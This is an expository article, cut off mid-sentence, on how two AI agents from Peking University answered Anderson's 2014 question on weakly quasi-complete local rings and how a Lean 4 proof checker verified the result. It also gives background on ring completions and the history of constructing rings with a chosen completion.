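# Peking University's Rethlas and Archon and their answer to Dan Anderson's 2014 problem in commutative algebra

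## The rings, the AI agents and the proof checker involved

In April 2026 a team led from Peking University reported that two AI systems had settled a question in commutative algebra, the study of number systems in which the order of multiplication makes no difference. The algebraist Dan Anderson had asked in 2014 whether every weakly quasi-complete Noetherian local ring is quasi-complete. Both properties concern how closely a shrinking sequence of ideals approaches its intersection, but the weak property sets this requirement for fewer sequences. One system, Rethlas, took about 45 minutes to find a ring that has the weak property but not the strong one, so the answer is no. The other, Archon, spent about 80 hours turning the argument into some 19,000 lines of code for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, and Lean accepted the result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*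 (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) describes both runs.

### Rings, ideals and primes

A commutative ring is a set whose elements can be added, subtracted and multiplied by the usual rules without leaving the set, and which contains an element 1. Division need not be possible. The whole numbers form a ring, for example, even though 3 ÷ 2 is not whole. Polynomials form another. An element whose inverse is also in the ring is called a unit. The only units among the whole numbers are 1 and −1, and among polynomials with complex coefficients they are the nonzero constants.

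An ideal is a part of a ring that is closed under addition, subtraction and multiplication by any element of the ring. The multiples of 6 form an ideal, written (6), in the whole numbers. In the ring of polynomials in x and y, the ideal (x, y) consists of all sums fx + gy, where f and g are polynomials. These are the polynomials without a constant term. An ideal is principal if a single element can generate it, as 6 generates (6). The ideal (x, y) is not principal, because a single generator would have to divide both x and y, and only nonzero constants do that, none of which are in (x, y).

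To form the quotient of a ring by an ideal, algebraists treat two elements as equal whenever their difference lies in the ideal. A clock face is the quotient of the whole numbers by (12), in which 15 and 3 are the same hour. On the clock, 3 × 4 = 0, although neither factor is 0. A nonzero ring in which the product of two nonzero elements is never 0 is an integral domain, or domain for short.

An ideal smaller than the whole ring is prime if, whenever it contains a product, it contains at least one of the two factors. So (5) is prime, but (12) is not, because it contains 3 × 4 but neither 3 nor 4. As the clock example suggests, an ideal is prime exactly when the quotient by it is a domain (Milne, *A Primer of Commutative Algebra*, 2020). In particular, the zero ideal is prime exactly when the ring is a domain.

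Samuel's *On Unique Factorization Domains* defines a unique factorization domain, or UFD, as a domain in which every nonzero element is a product of irreducible elements in only one way, up to units. The whole numbers are a UFD (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, apart from signs and order), and so are the polynomials in x and y. The polynomials in u and v whose terms all have even degree form a domain that is not a UFD. The elements u², v² and uv are irreducible in this ring because it does not contain u or v, so u²v² has two different factorizations, u² × v² and uv × uv. A closely related ring is central to the counterexample.

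A ring is Noetherian when every ideal in it has a finite list of generators. Milne proves that this is equivalent to requiring that any sequence of ideals in which each contains the one before eventually stops growing. Anderson's question is about shrinking sequences, which need not stop shrinking even in a Noetherian ring. In the integers, for example, the ideals (2), (4), (8), (16) and so on shrink forever, and only 0 lies in all of them.

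### Local rings, height and dimension

An ideal is maximal if no other ideal lies strictly between it and the whole ring. The whole numbers have infinitely many maximal ideals, one for each prime number. A local ring has exactly one, written m, and every element outside m is a unit. The usual way to make a local ring is to allow more denominators until only one maximal ideal is left.

The ring L consists of all fractions whose denominator is not divisible by 5. (Any prime p would work in place of 5.) It contains 3/4 and 7/2 but not 1/5. If 5 does not divide the numerator either, the inverse is in L. The only elements without inverses in L are the multiples of 5, which form the ideal m = (5). Every nonzero element of L is a power of 5 times a unit, so the nonzero ideals are L itself, (5), (25), (125) and so on.

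The ring S consists of all fractions f/g, where f and g are polynomials in x and y with complex coefficients and g is not zero at the origin (0, 0). This is the polynomial ring "localized at the origin". It contains 1/(1 + x) but not 1/x. The ideal m = (x, y) consists of the fractions that are zero at the origin. L and S are both Noetherian UFDs.

The height of a prime ideal is the number of steps in the longest chain of ever larger primes that ends with it. The dimension of a local ring is the height of m. In L the only chain runs from 0 to (5), so L has dimension 1. In S a longest chain runs from 0 to (y) to (x, y), so S has dimension 2. Geometrically, the zero ideal of S corresponds to the whole plane, (y) to the line y = 0, and (x, y) to the origin, which lies on that line. The primes of height one in S correspond to the irreducible curves through the origin.

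The counterexample relies on the fact that every prime ideal of height one in a UFD is principal. To prove this, take a nonzero element of the ideal and factor it into irreducibles. Since the ideal is prime, it contains one of those factors, say a, and in a UFD the ideal (a) is also prime. A prime ideal of height one contains no smaller nonzero prime ideal, so (a) is the whole ideal.

### Distance by powers of m, and completion

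The powers of m give a local ring a notion of distance, in which two elements are close if their difference lies in a high power of m. The ideal m^k consists of all sums of products of k elements of m. In L these are the multiples of 5^k, so 126 is much closer to 1 than 2 is, since 126 − 1 = 5³. In S they are the fractions whose expansion around the origin has no terms of degree below k. In a Noetherian local ring only 0 lies in every power of m, so two different elements are never at distance zero.

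A distance makes it possible to say whether a sequence converges. *Worksheet 20*, a set of exercises for an algebra course, defines a sequence as Cauchy if, for every t, all terms from some point on differ from one another by elements of m^t. The completion is the ring of all Cauchy sequences, where two sequences count as equal if their difference converges to zero. The same construction, with ordinary distance, produces the real numbers from the rational numbers.

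In the sequence 1, 1 + 5, 1 + 5 + 25, 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 and so on, each term multiplied by 1 − 5 equals 1 minus a power of 5. Those powers tend to zero, so the limit of the sequence is the inverse of 1 − 5, which is −1/4. This limit is not a whole number, but it is already in L.

The sequence 2, 7, 57, 182, ... has a limit outside L. Squaring the terms and adding 1 gives 5, 50, 3,250 and 33,125, which are divisible by 5, 25, 125 and 625 respectively. The pattern continues forever, and the limit is a square root of −1, which is not in L because no fraction squares to −1. The completion of L is the ring of 5-adic integers, and in general completing at a prime number p gives the p-adic integers.

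For S the completion is the ring of formal power series in x and y. These are infinite sums of terms of rising degree, with no requirement that they converge when one puts in numbers. Each series is the limit of its truncations, which are ordinary polynomials. Some series were in S from the start: 1 + x + x² + … is 1/(1 − x). Others are new, such as the series for e^x and the one for the square root of 1 + x,

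√(1 + x) = 1 + x/2 − x²/8 + x³/16 − …

A ring that contains all such limits is called complete. Imposing an equation on a ring and then completing it gives the same ring as completing first and then imposing the equation.

### A domain whose completion is not a domain

L and S remain domains when they are completed by adding their limits, but some domains do not. The standard example is the local ring of the curve y² = x²(1 + x) at the origin, where the curve loops back and crosses itself.

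The quotient of the polynomials in x and y by the ideal generated by y² − x²(1 + x) is a domain, because y² − x²(1 + x) cannot be factored. Any factors would have to be y − f and y + f for some polynomial f with f² = x²(1 + x), but x²(1 + x) has degree 3 and the square of a polynomial has even degree. Allowing denominators that are nonzero at the origin turns the quotient into a local ring, which is still a domain.

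In the completion the series for √(1 + x) is available, and the equation does factor:

y² − x²(1 + x) = (y − x√(1 + x)) (y + x√(1 + x)).

The left-hand side is zero in the quotient, so the product on the right is zero too. Neither factor is zero there, because each begins with a term of degree one (y − x and y + x respectively), while every nonzero multiple of y² − x²(1 + x) begins in degree two or higher. The completion is therefore not a domain, as *Lecture 4-3*, notes on algebra from the University of Washington, states for this curve.

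Another lecture in the Washington notes, *Lecture 5-12* (2025), derives the factorization without the square root. It starts from y + x and y − x and adds corrections one degree at a time. The first corrections, g₂ and h₂, must satisfy (y − x)g₂ + (y + x)h₂ = −x³, which has a solution because y − x and y + x together generate the ideal (x, y). Every later step works for the same reason. A tiny neighbourhood of the origin contains two separate strands that cross, and the completion describes only that neighbourhood, so it does not show that the strands join further out, around the loop. The local ring of this curve at the origin is therefore not analytically irreducible, meaning that its completion is not a domain.

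### Intersecting a prime of the completion with the ring

A Noetherian local ring sits inside its completion, so any ideal Q of the completion can be intersected with the original ring. Milne calls the result the contraction of Q. If Q is prime, its contraction is also prime, because the quotient of the original ring by the contraction sits inside the quotient of the completion by Q, and any subring of a domain is a domain.

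Prime ideals with one generator in the power series ring can contract to S in different ways. The ideal generated by y − x contracts to the ideal of S with the same generator, which defines the line y = x. The ideal generated by y − x√(1 + x) defines one strand of the looped curve, and it cannot contract to an ideal with that generator because S does not contain the square root. It contracts to the ideal of S generated by y² − x²(1 + x), which is the product of the expressions for the two strands and defines the entire curve.

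The ideal generated by y − (e^x − 1) is a nonzero prime of the completion, but its contraction to S is zero. If the contraction contained a nonzero fraction f/g, then substituting e^x − 1 for y would make the nonzero polynomial f vanish identically, and the exponential function satisfies no such polynomial equation.

In the counterexample that answers Anderson's question, every nonzero prime of the completion contracts to a nonzero prime, unlike the exponential prime in S, which contracts to zero. The ring therefore has the weak property. But it lacks the strong property because it has a prime element that splits in the completion, much as the equation of the looped curve does.

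### Agents

Rethlas and Archon are agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from readers before settling on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison (2025) explains in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that the model produces text, some of which requests an action, such as searching a database or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then uses the result to continue, making further requests until it reaches a stopping condition.

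The growing record of requests and outcomes acts as short-term memory. For longer-term memory, Willison suggests giving the model more tools that write notes and read them back. One model may also set goals for another. Both Peking University systems do all of this. Rethlas, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, looks up theorems in the literature and writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Archon, which ran through Anthropic's Claude Code, writes Lean code and reads the resulting error messages.

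The project uses two systems because prose proofs are hard to trust. Ju and colleagues point out that even experts' proofs may contain subtle flaws and language models are far less reliable than experts. Rethlas checks its own proofs, but its checker is also a language model.

### Lean 4 and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, one aim was that users would need to trust only a small logical core, the kernel. Lean 4 is the current major version. Lean is not an AI system, as Rothgang (2026) stresses in *Introduction to Mathlib*, but people can use AI to write Lean code.

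A very short Lean proof looks like this:

`example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. Here `rfl` is a tactic, a small program that constructs a proof, in this case by computing both sides and finding them the same. The kernel then checks the proof, applying the same rules whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model wrote it. A wrong step produces an error message, which makes Lean useful to an agent because it can read the error and try again.

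Formal proofs of research mathematics draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, because nobody could write them from nothing. Ju and colleagues reported that it had over 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions. By August 2026, Rothgang counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Mathlib includes rings, ideals and Noetherian local rings. If a proof needs a theory that Mathlib lacks, whoever formalizes the proof must build the theory or find a way around it.

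People usually write a long formal proof by setting out the main steps first and putting the word `sorry` wherever a proof is still missing. The Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder. Lean accepts it with a warning so that work can continue elsewhere. Archon also starts from a skeleton full of these placeholders and removes them one at a time.

### What a compiled proof leaves for people to check

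Lean's editor puts a tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is only `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a further command that lists every axiom on which a theorem rests. A missing proof appears there as an extra axiom, `sorryAx`. For a finished proof, the list should contain at most three axioms, all standard: that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one may choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that related elements become equal in a quotient.

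The same guide distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which set out to mislead the user or exploit bugs in the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class, for which it recommends Comparator, the tool that Ju and colleagues used. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the project in isolation, replays the proof through the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. One still has to trust Lean's logic, its kernel and Comparator, but not the 19,000 lines or the system that wrote them.

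Lean cannot establish whether the statement it checks is the right one. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean also does not assess whether a theorem is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

For Anderson's question, a person has to check about 30 lines of Lean. They define the two kinds of quasi-completeness and state that some Noetherian local ring has the weak property but not the strong one, with a deliberate `sorry` in place of the proof. Mathlib defines "ring", "local" and "Noetherian". If the word "Noetherian" had been missing, for example, Lean would still have accepted a proof, but the theorem would have been too weak to answer Anderson's question. A reader who knows the definitions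 can rule out such errors without reading the proof.

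## What Anderson asked in 2014 and what was known by 2016

### A question in a list of open problems

Dan Anderson was a member of the University of Iowa's mathematics department for three decades and chaired it for a time. He wrote more than 200 papers, some with his twin brother, and was elected a fellow of the American Mathematical Society (University of Iowa, 2017). His doctoral adviser was the algebraist Irving Kaplansky (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Daniel D. Anderson*). The department announced his death on 5 May 2022 (University of Iowa, *Articles from May 2022*, 2022).

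His question appeared in *Commutative Algebra* (2014), a volume edited by Fontana, Frisch and Glaz that grew mainly out of a 2012 conference in Graz, Austria. Cahen, Fontana and colleagues (2013) compiled the last chapter, *Open problems in commutative ring theory*, by asking the volume's contributors and other researchers for problems. They hoped these would "keep researchers happily busy for many years".

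Problem 8 in the list has two parts and draws on Anderson's 2014 chapter in the same volume, *Quasi-complete Semilocal Rings and Modules*. Part 8a reads, "Is a weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete?" The rings are Noetherian and local. Cahen and colleagues suggest no answer. In the chapter, Anderson says only that he knows of no weakly quasi-complete local ring that is not quasi-complete.

Anderson asked a question and did not conjecture an answer. His two conjectures in the chapter are each about a particular family of rings. One is attached to part 8b of the list, which may explain some of the later confusion. Ju and colleagues usually call the question Anderson's open problem, but they switch to "Anderson's conjecture" when they describe the formalization, and their public code has that name too. The label is inaccurate, and readers can't tell from it whether the system proved that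 the two properties coincide or that they differ.

### The two properties

Let R be a Noetherian local ring with maximal ideal m, and let A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … be a decreasing sequence of ideals in R. The intersection ⋂Aₙ consists of the elements that lie in all of them. R is quasi-complete if, for every such sequence and every whole number k ≥ 1, there is an index s with

A_s ⊆ (⋂Aₙ) + m^k.

In other words, every element of A_s differs from some element of the intersection by an element of m^k. A larger k means a smaller distance, so the ideals get arbitrarily close to their intersection.

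R is weakly quasi-complete if it satisfies this condition for all sequences with ⋂Aₙ = 0. For these the formula becomes

A_s ⊆ m^k.

A sequence violates the weak condition if zero is the only element in all the ideals, yet there is a fixed distance such that every ideal contains an element at least that far from zero. This element has to change repeatedly along the sequence, since each nonzero element is missing from some ideal.

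The ring L of fractions whose denominator is not divisible by 5 has both properties. Every nonzero ideal of L is generated by a power of 5, so a decreasing sequence of ideals either stops changing or runs through ever higher powers of 5. In the first case, the sequence reaches its intersection. In the second, the intersection is zero, and for each k the ideals are eventually contained in m^k. But L is not complete, since it lacks a square root of −1. L is a discrete valuation ring, which is a domain with a nonzero non-unit t such that every nonzero element is a unit times a power of t. By the same argument, every discrete valuation ring is quasi-complete, whether or not it is complete.

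The completion of L, the ring of 5-adic integers, has the same pattern of ideals as L, but only the completion is complete. Anderson points out that completeness, unlike quasi-completeness, therefore cannot be defined in terms of ideals alone. His chapter gives fifteen other conditions equivalent to quasi-completeness, some of which go back to work by E. W. Johnson and J. A. Johnson in the 1970s. One is that every ideal of the completion of R can be generated by elements of R. Another is that every element of the completion is an element of R times a unit of the completion. The square root of −1 that is missing from L meets this second condition because it is itself a unit.

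### Complete rings are quasi-complete

Claude Chevalley proved in 1943 that every complete Noetherian local ring is weakly quasi-complete, and the strong property follows easily. The proof shows where completeness matters, and Anderson's chapter in Fontana and colleagues' volume reproduces it in a more general form.

Suppose that R is complete and that ⋂Aₙ = 0. For a fixed k, the ideals Aₙ + m^k can shrink only finitely many times as n grows, because R/m^k is made up of finitely many finite-dimensional vector spaces and each strict decrease lowers their total dimension. Let C_k be an ideal Aₙ past the point where Aₙ + m^k stops shrinking, with n increasing as k does. Then C_k is contained in C_{k+1} + m^k.

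Now take any x in C_k. It is the sum of some a_k in m^k and some y_{k+1} in C_{k+1}. In the same way, y_{k+1} is the sum of some a_{k+1} in m^{k+1} and some y_{k+2} in C_{k+2}. Continuing like this gives

x = a_k + a_{k+1} + … + a_{k+j} + y_{k+j+1}

for every j. The terms a_k, a_{k+1}, … tend to zero, so in a complete ring their sum converges to an element a, which lies in m^k. The remainders y therefore converge to x − a. From some point on they all lie in any given C_n, and an ideal of a Noetherian local ring contains the limits of its own elements, so x − a lies in every C_n. Hence x − a = 0, and x = a is in m^k. Since x was arbitrary, C_k is contained in m^k, as the weak property requires. In a ring that is not complete, the sum may have no limit, and the argument breaks down.

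If the intersection A = ⋂Aₙ is not zero, one can work in the quotient R/A, which is also complete. The images of the ideals Aₙ in R/A intersect in zero, so the statement just proved applies and gives A_s ⊆ A + m^k in R.

This last step works for any Noetherian local ring R, complete or not. The strong condition for sequences with intersection A is the same as the weak condition in R/A, so R is quasi-complete exactly when every quotient of R is weakly quasi-complete. This is the first of two results by Anderson that the answer to his question depends on.

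### A test using the primes of the completion

A Noetherian local domain R is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime ideal of its completion R̂ contains a nonzero element of R. This criterion avoids checking every decreasing sequence of ideals, which is impractical. When it holds, algebraists say that R has a trivial generic formal fibre.

Ju and colleagues call this Farley's criterion, after Jonathan David Farley's 2016 paper *Quasi-Completeness and Localizations of Polynomial Domains*. But Farley credits the result to Anderson, whose chapter states and proves it.

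For one direction, suppose that some nonzero prime P of R̂ has only 0 in common with R. Write m̂ for the maximal ideal of R̂, and let

Iₙ = (P + m̂ⁿ) ∩ R.

These ideals of R decrease, and their intersection is zero, because an element in all of them is arbitrarily close to P and so lies in P, and the only element of R in P is 0. P also contains a nonzero x, which lies outside m̂^k for some k. For each n ≥ k there is an element rₙ of R with x − rₙ in m̂ⁿ. This rₙ is in Iₙ, because it differs from an element of P by an element of m̂ⁿ. But it is not in m^k, since x would then be in m̂^k. So no Iₙ is contained in m^k, and R is not weakly quasi-complete.

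For the other direction, suppose every nonzero prime of R̂ contains a nonzero element of R, and let A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … be ideals of R with intersection zero. If the ideals AₙR̂ they generate in the completion also have intersection zero, Chevalley's theorem for R̂ shows that some AₙR̂ lies in m̂^k, so Aₙ lies in m^k.

The remaining possibility is that some nonzero c lies in all the ideals AₙR̂. An element of R that lies in AₙR̂ already lies in Aₙ, so the ideal generated by c has only 0 in common with R. Let I be a maximal ideal among those that contain c and have only 0 in common with R. Then I is prime, because if a product uv were in I but neither factor were, adding u to I would bring in some nonzero r from R, and adding v would bring in some nonzero s. The product rs would lie in I and would be nonzero because R is a domain, contradicting the choice of I. So I is a nonzero prime of R̂ that contains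 no nonzero element of R, which the assumption rules out. Ju and colleagues give a version of this half that constructs c directly, one power of m at a time, instead of citing Chevalley's theorem.

### Domains of dimension one

Anderson's second result is that quasi-completeness, weak quasi-completeness and analytic irreducibility are equivalent for one-dimensional Noetherian local domains.

If R̂ is a domain, its only nonzero prime is m̂, which contains nonzero elements of R, so R is weakly quasi-complete by the criterion. The quotients of R by nonzero ideals are also weakly quasi-complete, because some power of the maximal ideal is zero in each of them and every decreasing sequence of ideals therefore stabilizes. Since all quotients of R are weakly quasi-complete, R is quasi-complete.

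If R̂ is not a domain, it has a nonzero prime ideal consisting of zero divisors, elements whose product with some nonzero element is zero. No nonzero element of R is a zero divisor in R, and none becomes one in R̂. The prime therefore contains no nonzero element of R, so R is not weakly quasi-complete. This half of the argument works in any dimension, so every weakly quasi-complete domain is analytically irreducible.

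The looped curve y² = x²(1 + x) provides an example. Its local ring at the origin is a one-dimensional domain whose completion is not a domain, so the ring cannot be weakly quasi-complete. The proof of the criterion shows how to find a sequence of ideals that violates the condition, using one strand of the curve,

y = x√(1 + x) = x + x²/2 − x³/8 + …

Let A₂ be the ideal generated by m² and y − x, let A₃ be generated by m³ and y − x − x²/2, and let A₄ be generated by m⁴ and y − x − x²/2 + x³/8. Each later ideal uses the next power of m and one more term of the series. The ideals decrease because each new term is already in the power of m used to generate the previous ideal.

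Substituting x√(1 + x) for y shows that their intersection is zero. The substitution turns every element of Aₙ into a power series divisible by xⁿ, so it turns any f that lies in every Aₙ into 0. Since y² equals x²(1 + x) in this ring, the numerator of f can be written as a + by, where a and b are polynomials in x. Then a + bx√(1 + x) = 0. If b were not 0, √(1 + x) would be a quotient of two polynomials, which it is not. So b is 0, and therefore a and f are also 0.

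But none of the ideals is contained in m². Each contains an element equal to y − x plus terms in m². The equation of the curve has no terms of degree one, so y − x is not in m², and neither is that element.

### The part of Problem 8 that Farley settled

In part 8b of the list, Anderson asked whether the ring of polynomials in n ≥ 2 variables over a field, localized at the origin, is quasi-complete or at least weakly quasi-complete. He conjectured that it is never even weakly quasi-complete and proved this for countable fields.

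With complex coefficients and two variables, the ring is S, and the prime of its completion generated by y − (e^x − 1) gives a direct proof. This prime contracts to zero because the exponential function satisfies no polynomial equation. Sorted by powers of e^x, such an equation would read

p₀(x) + p₁(x)e^x + … + p_d(x)e^{dx} = 0,

in which the p's are polynomials and p_d is not zero. But for large positive x the last term is far bigger than all the others together, so the sum cannot be zero. By the criterion, S is not weakly quasi-complete. A sequence that violates the condition looks much like the one for the curve. Its ideals are generated by mⁿ and y − x − x²/2 − x³/6 − …, cut off before degree n.

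The exponential series also works over other fields of characteristic zero, those in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0. In characteristic p, where p copies of 1 add up to 0, the series does not exist because its coefficients would require dividing by p.

Anderson's proof for countable fields counts primes, without using any particular power series. Over a countable field, the localized polynomial ring in two variables has only countably many height-one primes, but the power series ring has uncountably many. If every height-one prime of the power series ring contained a nonzero polynomial, each would contract to a height-one prime of the localized ring, generated by a single polynomial. Uncountably many of them would then contain the same generator p. But the power series ring is a UFD, so p has only finitely many irreducible factors there and lies in only finitely many height-one primes.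 Therefore some height-one prime of the power series ring contains no nonzero polynomial.

Farley extended this to every field. Any field k contains a smallest subfield K, which is either the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. Since K is countable, Anderson's proof gives a nonzero power series f over K such that no multiple of f by a series over K is a nonzero polynomial. Farley showed that the same holds for multiples of f by series over k. If f times some series g over k were a nonzero polynomial, one could write the coefficients of g in a basis of k as a vector space over K. Since the coefficients of f are in K, multiplying by f acts on each component of g separately. The product of f and at least one component would then be a nonzero polynomial over K, contrary to the choice of f. So the ideal generated by f in the power series ring over k contains no nonzero polynomial,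 and some prime ideal containing it also contains none.

The journal received the paper in November 2014, the year the list came out, and published it two years later. The paper proved a conjecture of Anderson's but left Problem 8a open, because a ring that has neither property does not show that the two properties differ.

### A weakly quasi-complete ring with a bad quotient

Given Anderson's result on quotients, showing that the answer to Problem 8a is no means finding a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

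Either half is easy to achieve alone. The local ring of the looped curve is a quotient of S and lacks the weak property, but S lacks it too. Complete rings have the weak property, but so do all their quotients, which are also complete. The ring must therefore be incomplete, but closer to its completion than S is. Incompleteness is not enough, even in dimension two. Anderson's example is the ring of polynomials in X over a complete discrete valuation ring with maximal ideal (t), localized at (t, X). This ring is not complete, but every element of its completion is a unit times an element of the ring, so it is quasi-complete and all its quotients have the weak property.

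Anderson's second result rules out one-dimensional domains, so the first domains to consider are two-dimensional. Let R be a two-dimensional Noetherian local domain, and let a be a prime element of R, so that (a) is a nonzero prime ideal. Then R/(a) is a one-dimensional domain, and it fails to be weakly quasi-complete exactly when its completion is not a domain. The completion is R̂/aR̂, so this happens exactly when a is not prime in R̂.

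So it is enough to find a two-dimensional domain R with a prime element that is not prime in the completion R̂, and such that every nonzero prime ideal of R̂ contains a nonzero element of R. Both conditions concern how R sits inside R̂. Using a theorem David Jensen published in 2006, one can choose R̂ first and then find a suitable R inside it.

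## How mathematicians built rings with a chosen completion, 1993 to 2006

Different local rings can have the same completion. The power series ring in x and y is the completion of S, the ring of fractions defined at the origin, and also of the larger ring of power series that converge near the origin. These two rings intersect the prime ideals of the completion differently. For example, the ideal generated by y − (e^x − 1) contains no nonzero element of S, but its generator is in the ring of convergent series.

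The generic formal fibre of a local domain A is the set of primes of its completion that contain no nonzero element of A. If the zero ideal is the only member, the fibre is trivial and A is weakly quasi-complete.

Algebraists can construct rings with a chosen completion instead of testing known rings one by one. They fix a complete local ring T and ask which smaller rings inside T have T as their completion, as in *Formal fibers of unique factorization domains*. If they can also choose the generic formal fibre, they can construct rings that are weakly quasi-complete.

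### From domains to UFDs with a chosen fibre

In 1986, Christer Lech gave two conditions for a complete local ring T with maximal ideal M to be the completion of a local domain. *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers* (Jensen, 2006) states that no nonzero integer may be a zero divisor in T and that, unless T is a field, no nonzero element of T may give 0 when multiplied by every element of M. These conditions exclude very little. The Stacks project's *Existence of bad local Noetherian rings* applies Lech's theorem to the ring of power series in x and y with y² set to 0. This ring is the completion of a domain, even though it is not a domain itself, since y is nonzero and its square is 0.

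Heitmann's *Characterization of completions of unique factorization domains* (1993) settled the same question for UFDs. A complete local ring is the completion of a UFD exactly when it is a field, a discrete valuation ring, or a ring of depth at least two in which no nonzero integer is a zero divisor. The depth of T is the length of the longest list of elements of M in which each is a non-zero-divisor once the earlier ones are set to 0.

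A local UFD of dimension one is a discrete valuation ring, because its maximal ideal has height one and is therefore generated by a single element. In higher dimensions, the maximal ideal contains a prime element a and an element b outside (a). Since (a) is prime, b is not a zero divisor modulo a. This remains true in the completion, which therefore has depth at least two.

Heitmann's theorem, which did not come from work on quasi-completeness, produced a UFD with two chains of primes that have the same ends but different lengths. No other prime can be inserted into either chain. Until then, nobody had known whether such a UFD existed, according to *Noncatenary Unique Factorization Domains* (Bonat and Loepp, 2024).

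In 1997 Susan Loepp added control over the generic formal fibre. In the version of her theorem that Jensen quotes, T is a complete local domain of dimension at least two that has as many elements as its residue field T/M and satisfies a depth condition due to Serre. One picks finitely many nonzero primes of T, other than M, none of which contains another or any nonzero integer. There is then a local UFD with completion T whose generic formal fibre consists of the chosen primes and all primes inside them. This fibre is not trivial, because the chosen primes are nonzero. Jensen's version gives a trivial fibre and doesn't require T to be a domain or to satisfy Serre's condition. Jensen proves it using Loepp's construction with a stronger form of one lemma.

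### Two conditions that make T the completion

The construction aims at two conditions from a proposition of Heitmann's, which Fleming, Ji and colleagues (2016), in *Completely Controlling the Dimensions of Formal Fiber Rings at Prime Ideals*, call the key idea. Let A be a subring of T whose only maximal ideal is M ∩ A. Then A is Noetherian and has completion T if

- every element of T differs from some element of A by an element of M², and
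- IT ∩ A = I for every finitely generated ideal I of A, where IT is the ideal that I generates in T.

By the first condition, A contains elements a₁, …, aₙ of M that generate M up to elements of M². By Nakayama's lemma, they generate M as an ideal of T, so every element of M² is a sum of terms aᵢaⱼt with t in T. Replacing each t by an element of A that differs from it by an element of M changes the sum only by an element of M³. Every element of T therefore differs from some element of A by an element of M³, and the same argument works for M⁴, M⁵ and so on. Elements of A thus come arbitrarily close to every element of T.

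The second condition, applied to the powers of the ideal (a₁, …, aₙ), implies that the elements of A in M^k are exactly those in the k-th power of A's own maximal ideal. Closeness therefore means the same in A as in T, and completing A gives T. The condition also makes A Noetherian. If I is any ideal of A, finitely many elements of I generate IT, because T is Noetherian. Let J be the ideal of A generated by those elements. Then I lies in JT ∩ A, which equals J by the second condition, so I is finitely generated.

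### N-subrings

The construction starts with a small subring of T and enlarges it step by step until both conditions hold. Heitmann introduced N-subrings to keep the intermediate rings under control. An N-subring of T is a UFD R inside T whose only maximal ideal is M ∩ R and which satisfies three conditions:

1. |R| ≤ max(ℵ₀, |T/M|), with equality only if T/M is countable. Here |R| is the number of elements of R, and ℵ₀ is the size of a countably infinite set.
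2. Q ∩ R = (0) for every associated prime Q of T.
3. If t in T is not a zero divisor and P is an associated prime of T/tT, then P ∩ R has height at most one.

An associated prime of T is a prime ideal consisting of all elements whose product with some fixed nonzero element is 0. The associated primes of T/tT are defined the same way, except that multiples of t count as 0. If T is a UFD, these are the ideals generated by the prime factors of t.

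The limit on size leaves enough elements of T to choose from at the next step. If T is the completion of a domain containing R, no nonzero element of R can be a zero divisor in T, and the condition on Q ensures this. The finished UFD must satisfy the condition on P, so the construction enforces it from the start. R need not be Noetherian. *Completions of Extremely Noncatenary Noetherian UFDs* (2025) still uses this definition.

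### Building the ring

For Anderson's question, T is a domain and the fibre should be trivial. If T contains the complex numbers, the starting ring is the field of rational numbers. (In general it consists of the integers in T, together with the inverses of those outside M.)

There are two kinds of task. For each element u of T, the final ring must contain an element that differs from u by an element of M². For each nonzero prime Q of T, it must contain a nonzero element of Q. Every prime of T has finitely many generators, so there are no more tasks than elements of T.

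Since T is uncountable, the tasks cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The axiom of choice provides a longer kind of list, a well-ordering, in which every nonempty set of tasks has a first member. This list continues after all the finitely numbered tasks with another task, then the next, and so on. One can arrange it so that fewer than |T| tasks precede any given task. Each task enlarges the ring only slightly, so if |T| = |T/M|, every intermediate ring has fewer elements than T/M.

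Suppose the current ring R contains no nonzero element of Q and must be enlarged to include one. Adding an arbitrary element of Q could destroy unique factorization or violate the condition on P. Jensen therefore looks for an element t of Q that is transcendental modulo every associated prime P of T/rT, for every nonzero r in R, meaning that t satisfies no polynomial equation over R modulo any of these primes.

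Such a t exists because the elements to avoid cannot fill Q. For each P, they form cosets of P, which are sets whose elements differ from one another by elements of P. Each polynomial has only finitely many roots modulo P, and each r gives only finitely many primes P. In total there are fewer than |T/M| cosets to avoid. A lemma in the paper by Fleming and colleagues shows that so few cosets cannot cover Q unless Q lies inside one of the primes. Similarly, countably many lines cannot cover the plane ℂ², because any other line meets each of them in at most one point, which leaves most of its points uncovered.

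The next ring consists of the polynomials in t with coefficients in R, together with inverses for those outside M. Because t is transcendental, polynomials in t behave like ordinary polynomials, so the new ring is a UFD and prime elements of R remain prime in it. If a polynomial in t lies in one of the primes P, all its coefficients do too, so the height of P's intersection with the new ring is no greater than that of its intersection with R.

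To approximate an element u, one adds u + x to the ring, choosing x in M² so that u + x is transcendental in the same sense. The same counting argument shows that such an x exists.

**Closing up ideals.** The condition IT ∩ A = I can fail for an intermediate ring R. Suppose that y₁, y₂ and c are in R, and that c = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ for some x₁ and x₂ in T. Then c lies in the ideal that y₁ and y₂ generate in T, but perhaps not in the one they generate in R. Adding x₁ and x₂ would repair this, but they might satisfy unwanted equations. Fortunately there is some freedom, because for every z in T

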